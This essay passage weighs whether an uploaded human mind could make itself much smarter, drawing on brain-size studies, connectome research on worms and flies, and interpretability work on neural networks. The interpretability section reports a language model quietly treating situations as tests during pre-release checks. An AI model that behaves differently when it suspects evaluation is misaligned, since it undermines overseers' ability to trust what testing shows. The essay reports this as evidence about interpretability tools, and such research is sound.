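Yudkowsky adds that even if human evolution had been stuck for a long time, a limit on what evolution can do with neurons might not apply to what programmers can do with transistors. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a computer chip carries out billions of steps per second. Chalmers similarly argues that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, and that there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top of what a computing system could achieve.

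The argument would not be persuasive if no mind could be much more intelligent than a human. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* suggests that intelligence tends to undermine the cooperation a species needs, because cleverer primates are better at cheating each other and cheating breaks up large groups. This could explain why evolution rarely produces very intelligent social animals, but it gives no reason why a single mind, or a group of copies of one trustworthy person, could not be more intelligent than a human.

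*Limits to Learning* proposes that the available data limits intelligence. Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes are only distantly related, yet they have reached fairly similar levels of intelligence. If data is the constraint, giving an upload more neurons might achieve little. But an upload running at 1,000 times human speed could read far more than anyone can in a biological lifetime, so its limit would be higher than a human's.

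*Satori Before Singularity* separates the effects of speed from those of greater intelligence. It imagines human-level minds living at enormous speed in a virtual utopia, where nobody competes for food or energy, and considers whether a more intelligent mind could go further if their progress eventually reached a limit. The essay argues for a qualified yes, because human cognition has a specific limitation that extra time would not remove.

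In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. This is some evidence that the best humans are not at the limit for minds in general, although Go is a narrow skill. It is not evidence about emulated brains, because AlphaGo is not a copy of a brain.

The coincidence argument counts against humans having the highest possible intelligence, because nothing connects that level with the first species to do science. It also doesn't count against human intelligence being at a local maximum. Natural selection keeps small improvements and discards small defects, so a lineage tends to improve until no small change would help. A human brain at a local maximum would therefore be unsurprising.

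Humans may not have had time to reach a natural limit on intelligence. According to Yudkowsky, the brain tripled in size relative to the body in the roughly five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, which suggests that intelligence was still increasing. But Yudkowsky's paper also describes upper bounds on intelligence that have held for the last fifty thousand years. If the increase did stop, the cause matters a great deal for an upload.

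### Why evolution has not already made people cleverer

If a small change to the brain would make people more intelligent, and intelligence helped our ancestors survive, natural selection should already have produced that change. If it hasn't, perhaps the change has a hidden drawback or doesn't work.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn this objection into a test for any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and take it seriously because the brain is extremely complex and poorly understood. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, warns that attempts to enhance such systems "often fail or backfire".

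Yudkowsky gives an example of how a change that looks sensible could backfire. A region of the brain seems to be specialised for recognising faces, but evidence from brain damage suggests that people also use it to acquire other fine visual expertise. A mathematician's upload that deleted the region to make room for something more useful might no longer be able to learn to tell similar diagrams apart.

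Bostrom and Sandberg nevertheless think many enhancements can pass the test. An enhancement can pass if conditions have changed since the trait evolved, if people want something other than what selection favoured, or if evolution was unable to produce the improvement.

The first of these exceptions, which they call changed trade-offs, seems to fit uploads especially well. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy had to improve survival or reproduction enough to make up for the extra calories. A baby's head also had to fit through a birth canal that walking upright keeps narrow. Children could have been born with smaller heads and grown more after birth, but a longer childhood was much more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now. Evolution may therefore have stopped at the present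 brain because the drawbacks of a better one outweighed its benefits.

An upload's brain doesn't have to fit inside a skull or through a birth canal, and it doesn't need food. A larger one would need more computing power and electricity, but the upload might gladly pay for them. Some gains might not require a larger brain. Bostrom and Sandberg cite studies in which a short period of hard thinking lowered blood glucose by about 5%, and others in which extra glucose improved performance on demanding tasks. An emulation that models glucose could hold its level steady.

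The demands on the mind have changed as well. A hunter-gatherer had to notice a predator at the edge of vision and seldom needed to count past ten. A mathematician may want to ignore everything around her for hours, and her upload could safely give up some peripheral awareness to concentrate better. This change would probably help an easily distracted person more than someone who already concentrates well, so it might bring many uploads closer to the best humans without taking any of them much past that level.

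A trait that saves energy may still be useful when energy is plentiful, because it may also serve other purposes. Bostrom and Sandberg caution that sleep does more than save energy, and that scientists poorly understand its other functions. An upload that stopped sleeping because it had plenty of electricity might lose something it needs.

A more basic difficulty is that the limits set by the skull and by birth applied while the brain was evolving and growing. Removing them afterwards adds no neurons, and running the upload on a larger computer wouldn't either. Whether an upload with added neurons would be more intelligent depends on what extra brain tissue does.

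### Do bigger brains make people more intelligent?

People with larger brains do tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled the results of 86 studies that had measured brain volume in living people. Theirs was the fourth such meta-analysis. On the scale used here, 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly:

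| Year of meta-analysis | Independent samples | People | Correlation | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 33 | 1,530 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 2015 | 120 | 6,778 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 2017 | 32 | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 2022 | 194 | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |

The 2017 analysis used only part of the 2015 data and estimated that the best tests would show a correlation of about 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues tried many reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies. Most gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37. They also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the figures somewhat. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a similar correlation, 0.276, among 18,426 middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a British health database.

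This relationship is weak. Intelligence tests usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so with a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. Even on the very generous assumption that enlarging a brain would have the same effect, a gain of 30 points would require an enlargement of more than eight standard deviations, far outside the range the studies covered.

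A correlation across people also may not mean that brain size itself affects intelligence. Families with larger brains might also have better schools, for example. Comparing siblings helps rule out such explanations. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, an early study of 36 sibling pairs, found no link. Lee and Morris (2025) describe later work in which the sibling with the larger brain tended to have the higher IQ.

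Genetics provides another test of whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also tend to raise test scores. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) found that at all 24 places in the genome most clearly associated with brain volume, the variant that went with a larger brain also went with higher scores. But of 243 places associated with intelligence, only 151, or 62%, affected brain volume in the same direction, when chance alone would give about half. Many variants must therefore affect intelligence in some way other than through brain size.

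Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain volume and intelligence is probably causal, but note that the genetic pattern weakened when larger studies identified more variants. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. The brain's organisation matters too. Men's and women's brains differ considerably in average size, but their average intelligence differs very little or not at all, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain compensate.

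Even if extra neurons are what make the difference, these studies provide little evidence about what would happen if an upload added them. People with large brains have had most of their extra neurons since early life, and those neurons formed connections as these people learned to see, talk and count. Another genetic study, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, links a larger head in infancy to better test scores, which is also evidence about early growth.

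Neurons added to an adult upload would have no learned connections, and the circuits around them would have developed without them. They might do nothing, interfere with what already worked, or become useful after years of further learning, which a fast upload could fit into a few days. The correlation is compatible with all three outcomes.

### Wanting what evolution did not favour

Bostrom and Sandberg call their second exception value discordance. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people often want other things. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is contraception, which many people consider a great improvement although it defeats evolution's apparent purpose.

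Mathematical ability could be a similar case. A brain better suited to mathematics might have been worse at courtship, or at noticing who was angry with whom. Our mathematician might accept that trade-off. Her upload has even less reason to care about reproductive success, since it can copy itself without having children.

This reasoning only works if somebody can identify the disadvantage. If greater mathematical ability would have been easy to evolve, and nobody can explain why it didn't, it may have an effect that nobody has thought of. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that this effect could be very bad, such as a serious medical problem. Freedom from natural selection would not protect an upload from an effect such as seizures.

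Boredom shows how hard it can be to list all the drawbacks of changing a mind. Yudkowsky suggests that people who could edit their own minds would want a "volume control" for boredom. Evolution would not have favored such a control in our ancestors, because someone who happily scraped the same hide all week might starve. An upload with a reliable power supply would not face this risk. But boredom may also be what makes a mathematician give up on a hopeless approach, and an uploaded mathematician who turned it off could contentedly spend a subjective century on the wrong idea.

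### What evolution could not reach

The remaining exception covers improvements that would have increased our ancestors' reproductive success but that evolution could not produce, or has not produced yet.

Evolution is slow, so some people may already carry helpful genetic variants that have not had time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate how long a recessive mutation (one that has an effect only when a person inherits it from both parents) would take to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. If the mutation raises reproductive success by 0.1%, this takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years. Even with a 10% advantage, it takes 2,300 years. An upload could copy a successful change to all its other copies almost at once, but it couldn't simply install a helpful variant. Many genes affect the mind by guiding how a brain grows, and an upload's brain has already grown.

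Evolution also works with limited materials. Cells build with proteins, in water, so no animal could have evolved a silicon chip to assist its neurons. An upload already runs on chips, and a programmer could connect a calculator or a database directly to its simulated neurons. This might add less than it seems to, because mathematicians already use computers, and a direct connection would mainly save them typing and reading. It would help them understand more only if they could think with the results in ways they can't when the results are on a screen.

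Finally, evolution can get stuck. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with the appendix. People might well have been better off without one before surgery existed, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected. Each step towards getting rid of it made things worse, so it stayed, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one go.

Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to explain why evolution has trouble with improvements that need several new parts at once. Suppose an eye required five independent genes, and 20% of people carried each one. Only 0.2⁵ of people, or 1 in 3,125, would have all five. The genes would do nothing for anyone else, so selection would only weakly favor them. Evolution can therefore build complicated organs only if each part is useful when it first appears, while engineers can plan all five parts and install them together.

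An upload might leave a local maximum in the same way. If the human brain is at one, coordinated changes could produce a better design even though each change alone would do harm. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs that constrain human cognition need not limit artificial minds. This is convincing for a mind designed for computer chips. An upload would run on chips but still have a design that evolved for living tissue, so it would escape those trade-offs only to the extent that it was redesigned.

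A universal limit at the human level is therefore very unlikely, and because the trade-offs have changed, some fairly simple improvements to a brain plausibly exist. Simple improvements are much less certain to help someone already among the best mathematicians alive. The changes useful to her may be mostly coordinated ones.

Blind search, in which an upload tries random changes on its copies, is bad at finding improvements that require several changes at once. Like natural selection, it would tend to stop at a design that no single small change could improve, even if better designs existed. It might get a little further than evolution did because energy is now more plentiful, and the upload could keep a copy that had got worse in the hope that a second change would make up for the first. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of changes. With 1,000 possible changes,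 there are more than 8 trillion ways to choose five. A million copies that each tested one combination a day would need over 22,000 years to try them all. An upload that understood what the parts of its brain were for could rule out nearly all of these combinations without testing them.

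## The difference between reading a mind's workings and understanding them

The second premise of the optimistic argument is that an upload could understand its own workings by reading them. Someone else could also do the reading. Suppose a team of neuroscientists has an emulation of our mathematician, can read and change anything in it, and wants to find out how she thinks of proofs.

### Access, legibility, grasp and prediction

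A mind is transparent if investigators have access to its parts and the parts are legible, meaning that investigators can work out what each one does. They can have access to parts that aren't legible. They can also know what each part does without understanding how the parts together produce thought, and they can understand that without being able to predict the effect of a change. People who expect transparency to make uploads improvable usually assume that investigators would have both this understanding and the ability to predict.

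Scholars can see every mark on the surviving clay tablets in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but nobody can read the language. Being able to read every part of a system doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, either. A new employee of a large company can look up what each of its 5,000 people does and still not know why the company keeps launching products that don't sell. And people can understand how a system works without being able to predict it. Meteorologists know how thunderstorms form, but they can't forecast one six weeks ahead, because tiny errors in their measurements of the atmosphere grow too quickly.

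Prediction can also come before understanding. Anaesthetists know how much of a drug will make a patient unconscious, although researchers still disagree about how the drug does it.

With an emulation, the team could predict the effect of a change without understanding it, by making the change in a copy of the mathematician and running the copy. But each test would show only what one change does to one brain. To rule out bad changes before trying them, the team would need some theory of the mathematician's brain, just as an engineer needs mechanics to predict how an untested car will behave in a crash.

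### Evolved brains and documented ones

Rabbit and chimpanzee brains baffle neuroscientists in many of the same ways as human brains, so the main obstacle to understanding human brains is not that they are our own. Optimists think brains are hard to understand because evolution built them by adding one makeshift solution to another over millions of years, and because living tissue is hard to probe.

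They contrast the brain with a designed mind. Such a mind might consist of cleanly separated modules, with source code (the text programmers write and read), documentation and perhaps even proofs that some modules work as intended. Other modules might remain mysterious, but each would have a label stating what engineers had trained it to do, how reliably it did so in tests and what the rest of the mind assumes about it. To help this mind remember more, an engineer could double the storage for facts from 4 to 8 gigabytes in a new copy and keep the old copy in case of trouble. The engineer might miss subtle damage but would at least know which part to change.

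Memory dumps and source code offer a similar comparison. A memory dump is a raw copy of the numbers in a computer's memory while a program runs. It contains everything the program is working with at that moment, but a programmer improving the program would much rather have the source code too. Source code names things, divides the work into functions and often explains why they are there. This can make a large program many times faster to improve. A sceptic might object that source code gives no fundamentally new power, since a patient reader could extract the same information from the dump. Optimists can accept this, because their claim is about efficiency.

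An emulated brain is much more like the memory dump. Its source code would only describe how to update simulated neurons from one moment to the next, and would be the same for a mathematician and a florist. Whatever makes the mathematician good at proofs would be in the database of neurons and synapses that the code works through, which would have no comments explaining it. The brain may well be harder to read than a dump, because a programmer studying a dump knows that another person wrote the program and can guess at that person's habits.

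Uploading would therefore make the brain easy to probe but leave it as disorderly as evolution made it. Rabbit brains are both hard to probe and disorderly, so studying them can't show which obstacle matters more. Better evidence comes from systems that investigators can already inspect completely, or nearly so.

### A video-game chip as a test subject

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and every connection between them, and built a simulator that could run the original games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the chip's state.

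This lends a little support to the idea that people can copy a system without a theory of the whole. The simulator reproduces the transistors and their connections, and the games run on it. Copying was easier because transistors, unlike neurons, respond to their inputs in a simple, known way.

Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. They then removed each transistor in turn to see which games would still start, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need when another didn't, so it would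 be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialised for that game.

Other methods misled in similar ways:

| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types | There is one physical type |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors are not directly related to it |
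| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that differ by region, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing which regions' activity predicts activity elsewhere | In Pitfall, one store of numbers seems not to influence others | It does influence them |

Some findings were true. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying signals picked up the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses led to the explanation a student of electrical engineering can give, which is that the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and perhaps stores the result.

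A human brain should be harder to understand than the chip in several respects. The chip always does the same thing in the same circumstances, whereas neurons are partly random, and the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Yet Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, which evolved and work very differently. The methods of neuroscience might suit a brain better than a chip, although they see little reason to think so.

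The study also reveals more about the methods than about the chip. It analysed only the start-up of three complicated games, and it suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. It also suggests that someone who already understood binary numbers, and could control the inputs and outputs of one region of the chip, might find the circuit that adds. Good experiments depend on having some idea of what to look for. Engineers know which operations a processor performs because people designed it, but nobody has an equivalent list for a mathematician's brain.

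State of Brain Emulation 2025 (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, says brain emulation's main need is more and better experimental data. Jonas and Kording argue that no amount of data will produce understanding without better ways to analyse it. Both claims can be right, because copying a brain may take much less theory than explaining it.

### Worms, flies and their wiring diagrams

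In 1999 Billy Brown doubted that anyone could easily work out what a few hundred neurons were doing. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300, and in 1986, after some 15 years of work, biologists published a wiring diagram showing every neuron's connections. Four decades later, researchers are still working out what they can learn from it about the living worm.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between a worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated one neuron at a time, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 animals, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

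The team then simulated the same experiment on a model built from the wiring diagram. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest. But overall, the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the connection strengths to fit the measurements helped, but the agreement remained poor.

One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it excited several neurons that, judging by the wiring, it should hardly affect. In worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release, those responses shrank or disappeared. The comparison has weaknesses because the model relied on assumptions about how neurons behave, and the engineered worms were immobilised and less active than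 wild ones.

This is mostly a problem of access, because people had a very good map of one kind of connection but lacked information about another. A working emulation would already include any of those signals that mattered, so the team studying our mathematician would start with much more than a wiring diagram.

Researchers have nevertheless explained one small part of the worm's behaviour. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 core neurons involved in crawling, driven by more than 100 others. Fitted to whole-brain recordings, the model reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. It is also small enough to analyse, and the paper's journal version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, reports that without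 any input the core neurons settle into a state that favours going forwards.

*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Its model learns a statistical relationship between neural activity and the shape of the worm's body, so it can predict movement from neural recordings and vice versa. To keep the model manageable, it relates each neuron to the worm's behaviour but not directly to other neurons. The predictions still work even though the model leaves out the circuit that produces the movement.

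Even a sound explanation can leave particular events unpredictable. A worm looking for food moves in straight runs and sudden turns, and its runs are longer when conditions are improving. *The beginning of connectomics*, a commentary on the 1986 diagram, says this lets us predict that the worm will end up somewhere better, but not when it will turn. This kind of knowledge would be enough for some improvements. The team might know that a change would help the mathematician abandon hopeless approaches sooner, but not know which ones she would abandon.

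Wiring seems to reveal more about flies. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put the wiring of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, into a simulated body. They didn't train any part of the model, and they kept the settings of an earlier brain model. The simulated fly got around obstacles to reach 95% of odor sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which but kept the number of connections the same, it reached 18%.

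The researchers also checked 15 neural pathways that experiments on real flies had linked to particular behaviours, using criteria for success they had written down beforehand. Seven passed, and some of the failures had identifiable causes, such as an electrical connection that the map doesn't show. In one of the successes, the model correctly reproduced how bitter tastes suppress a fly's feeding response to sugar. The researchers had predicted that it would get this wrong, because most of the direct connections onto the relevant neuron were excitatory. They could trace every connection in the circuit and run it as often as they liked, but their reading of it still led them to expect the wrong result.

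### Networks made of readable numbers

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, often called neurons, linked by adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the general layout, and training sets the numbers. Nobody decides what an individual neuron will do, so a trained network, like a brain, has no documentation for its parts. But researchers can read and change every number and repeat a run exactly. Of the systems people can study now, these networks are probably the closest to what the mathematician's investigators would face.

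Interpretability research, the attempt to work out what happens inside such networks, went badly for a long time. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023, researchers at the AI company OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

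If networks are tangled in this way, one remedy is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the tangled activity as a set of simpler features. Researchers can measure how much this translation loses by feeding it back into the original model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing so at a single layer usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so the translation had evidently lost a lot of what the model had learned.

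Two leading teams have since changed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind said they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at the AI company Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now favours work likely to make AI safer within six to 18 months, partly because the company urgently needs to investigate misbehaviour in its current models. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while tools that translate some of its internal activity into words have made good progress.

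*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to turn this list into a short description, and another learns to turn the description back into the numbers. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description carried more information. In checks before a new model's release, these descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning it, and other methods supported this reading.

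A tool like this would be very useful to our mathematician, since it might reveal that she had spent three hours assuming something false without noticing. But it would describe her thoughts without explaining how her brain arrived at them, or which synapses to change so that she would notice such assumptions sooner. The training also doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so someone has to check them. Lindsey considers the present tools too unreliable to serve as the main protection against a misbehaving model, and they would also be an unreliable guide for editing an uploaded brain.

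The most optimistic recent claim is that the parts of neural networks were never as tangled as they seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions started with one and branched out from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

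Cammarata, who also started the 2023 project, calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The old and new figures come from different models and methods, so they don't measure a rise from 1.7% to 90%. Still, a gap this large suggests that poor tools had made networks look more disorderly than they are. Brains might also be more orderly than current tools make them look.

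Another of Cammarata's results is less encouraging for uploads. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an image-recognition network from the field's early days. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, nearly all the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. So how easy a system is to interpret can depend heavily on how it is built. Engineers can train a new network with a cleaner design, but the team can't rebuild the mathematician's brain that way and expect to get the same person.

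Knowing the jobs of the neurons is also only part of understanding the network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that one can predict when neurons will fire from short descriptions of them. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but recalls that the field originally wanted something like readable source code, which would explain unexpected behaviour and perhaps reveal problems before they occurred. A list of neurons and their jobs is closer to a company's staff directory, which is very useful for investigating how the company makes decisions but doesn't explain how it makes them.

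### What unlimited experiments would add

Optimists can answer that nobody has ever had a brain they could experiment on as freely as an emulation. Recording a neuron in an emulation means copying a number. Mark Humphries explains in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* why a living brain may never allow such free experimentation. Explaining behaviour may require recording a large fraction of the brain's neurons while stimulating many others, and light may be the only way to do this precisely enough. But brain tissue scatters light, the light heats neurons and alters their firing, and the lenses needed to reach deep structures destroy cells on the way.

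The team could also repeat an experiment exactly. Randi and colleagues found that the same neuron often responded differently to the same stimulation, even in the same worm, perhaps because the worm's state had changed. The team could start every run of an emulation from the same saved state, with the same simulated randomness. If they altered a single synapse between two runs, that change would have caused every difference between them. The team could also isolate one region and choose the signals it receives. Jonas and Kording thought this kind of control might make it possible to find an adding circuit.

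Being able to run unlimited experiments on a simulated brain doesn't prevent people from misreading the results, as the simulated fly shows. Minnick and colleagues shuffled its wiring, disabled a learning centre called the mushroom body, and replayed the movements of an earlier walk with the senses switched off. With the replay, the fly reached only 2% of the smells, so it must normally steer by its senses rather than follow a lucky route. Disabling the mushroom body was almost as damaging, but that result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers' own rule for connecting the brain to the body made turning depend partly on the mushroom body's output.

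The team also can't test every combination of neurons, because there are too many, as in a blind search for improvements. A thousand copies of the mathematician, each testing the removal of one neuron per second, could test all 86 billion neurons in less than three years. Testing every pair would take more than 100 billion years, and many of the brain's functions probably involve thousands of neurons that can partly substitute for each other. The team would have to guess which neurons work together and what they do, and then test the guess. Jonas and Kording note that this works if the brain is simple enough for somebody to guess a roughly correct model, but that otherwise it may never succeed.

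Artificial networks are the best indication of how the work might go, because their investigators already have this freedom. They have learned a lot about what individual neurons do and can partly read what a model is processing, but they don't have a complete account of any large model. Progress may speed up now that AI systems can run many of the experiments, and the mathematician's team could use such systems too, or copies of its own best members. Premise 2 is too simple, because reading alone did not enable investigators to understand the chip, the fly or the networks. Reading combined with many well-chosen experiments would quite plausibly explain some of the mathematician's mechanisms, which is all the modest conclusion requires. The strong conclusion requires an explanation of whatever makes her good at research, and nobody has yet explained an ability that complex in any network,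 biological or artificial.

Humphries suggests that medicine may not need a complete explanation of the brain. If researchers could predict behaviour from brain activity, and predict how a treatment would change both, they could repair a malfunctioning brain without fully understanding it. Advances in AI, from face recognition to language, show that prediction can advance far beyond understanding. But researchers repairing a brain can learn from many healthy brains and use them as a target. No recordings exist of a brain that can hold eight unfamiliar ideas in mind at once, so a system trained on human brains would have to make predictions about a brain unlike any in its training data. Researchers enhancing an upload would need either a theory that holds beyond the human range or a safe way to experiment.

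## Whether a mind can understand itself

With enough experiments, a team of neuroscientists might work out a theory of how our mathematician thinks. Some sceptics argue that this is impossible in principle, because no mind can understand a mind as complex as its own. If they are right, the second premise of the optimistic argument is false, however orderly the brain turns out to be.

In the best-known version, the physicist Emerson Pugh said that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be "so simple that we couldn't". O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by Pugh's son George, who dated it to about 1938. Some later writers credited the biologist Lyall Watson instead.

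### Pugh's saying as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the saying might go like this:

1. To understand something, a mind must contain a model of it.
2. A mind can contain models only of things less complex than itself.
3. No mind is less complex than itself.
4. Therefore no mind can understand itself.

Pugh adds that a simpler brain wouldn't help, because its owner would get worse at understanding as fast as the brain got easier to understand.

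The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove it in his 1952 psychology book, *The Sensory Order*, by treating explanation as a kind of sorting. A machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond to many lengths, although each object has only one. If objects can differ in ten yes-or-no properties, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) kinds of object, and the machine needs a different response for each. Hayek inferred that whatever explains a thing must be more complex than the thing, so the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

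This proof is flawed because it compares the number of properties the object has (ten) with the number of possible responses the machine has (1,024). Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so a machine with ten switches, plus the parts needed to set and read them, could respond differently to every kind of object. It would have to be only a little more complex than the objects, not a hundred times more. The proof still leaves a concern about space, since a full model of a thing takes up about as much room as the thing itself, and the mind needs more room to use the model.

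A separate weakness of Pugh's twist is that it assumes the ability needed to understand a brain rises in step with the brain's complexity. A more complex brain may only take longer to understand, just as someone who has learned to read can get through a long book as well as a short one, given more time.

Hayek's conclusion is also milder than Pugh's. He thought people could understand the principle on which the brain works, but not explain in detail what a brain does in particular circumstances. He compared this to knowing how waves form without being able to predict the shape of a wave at a particular spot. Shipbuilders can use that kind of knowledge to design hulls for rough seas. Hayek even allowed that people who knew the principle might build a machine that fully reproduced a brain's action and predicted its behaviour, which nearly describes an emulation.

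### Room for a description of oneself

If a complete record of a mind's contents would fill all the room the mind has for information, the mind would have no room left to think about the record. The record would also be part of the mind, so to be complete it would have to include a record of itself, then a record of that record, and so on forever. Hayek thought that a full scientific account of how we picture the world would run into this regress.

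In *Ask LW*, an online discussion, one participant tried to answer a friend who had argued this way. The participant proposed adding a larger "co-brain" that would perceive everything the first brain did, then a "co-co-brain" to perceive the co-brain, and so on without end. This seems to restate the problem, because the newest brain always goes unobserved. Another participant pointed out that the series is unnecessary, because programmers can already write quines, which are programs that output their own source code.

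A quine is a program that prints its own complete text without looking the text up anywhere. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program has two instructions. The first stores the 16 characters between the quotation marks under the name `s`. The second, `print(s%s)`, inserts a copy of the stored text into the stored text itself and prints the result. The code `%r` marks where the copy goes and puts quotation marks around it, while `%%` produces a single per cent sign. So `s=%r` becomes `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)'`, where the codes inside the copy stay as they are because Python doesn't process it again. The rest of the stored text, `;print(s%%s)`, becomes `;print(s%s)`. Together, the two pieces make up the original 31-character program.

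There is no regress, because the program never contains a full copy of itself. It uses the same 16 characters twice, first as a recipe and then as an ingredient. A program can also do something with its self-description besides printing it. This one calculates its own length and prints the answer, 41:

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

Quines therefore show that something can contain the means to describe itself completely. They don't show that anything can understand itself, because a complete list of an upload's synapses may not be understandable. Unlike a quine's text, a mind also changes as it thinks. An upload that studied its own memory would keep adding to it, so it would have to work from a snapshot that was always slightly out of date. Doctors also work from slightly outdated images when they read X-rays, and the delay rarely matters.

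The quine's output also takes up more room than the recipe that produces it, and the program sends that output to a screen. People deal with a shortage of space similarly. A participant in *Ask LW* observed that people very rarely understand anything fully with only what is in their heads, and that they use pen and paper even for a math problem. An upload's snapshot would be a file on a disk. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses took ten bytes to describe, the file would take up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and none of it would have to fit inside the mind reading it.

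Understanding something usually takes much less room than describing it completely. In the discussion's example, a few laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, so nobody tracks every particle. Most people would agree that knowing these laws shows more understanding than running a full simulation would.

Whether the brain has such laws is an open question. Maguire and Maguire (2011), in *Understanding the complexity of the mind*, treat every scientific theory as a way of compressing observations. Kepler's three laws, for example, replaced the circles upon circles of Ptolemy's astronomy. No theory can shorten a list of numbers from a fair roulette wheel, because the list contains no patterns. Maguire and Maguire suggest that the mind lies between these cases and may be "deep", a technical term meaning that there are always more patterns to find, each harder to find and less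 useful than the last.

This is a conjecture, supported partly by analogy with theorems about mathematics and computing. The brain's general plan, at least, must be quite compressible, because the human genome guides the growth of the whole brain and its roughly three billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte. But short instructions can still be very hard to follow, and the genome omits everything a person learns. If the mind is deep, the first discoveries about it would be the most rewarding, which would suit an upload that needed only a few discoveries better than one that needed a never-ending supply.

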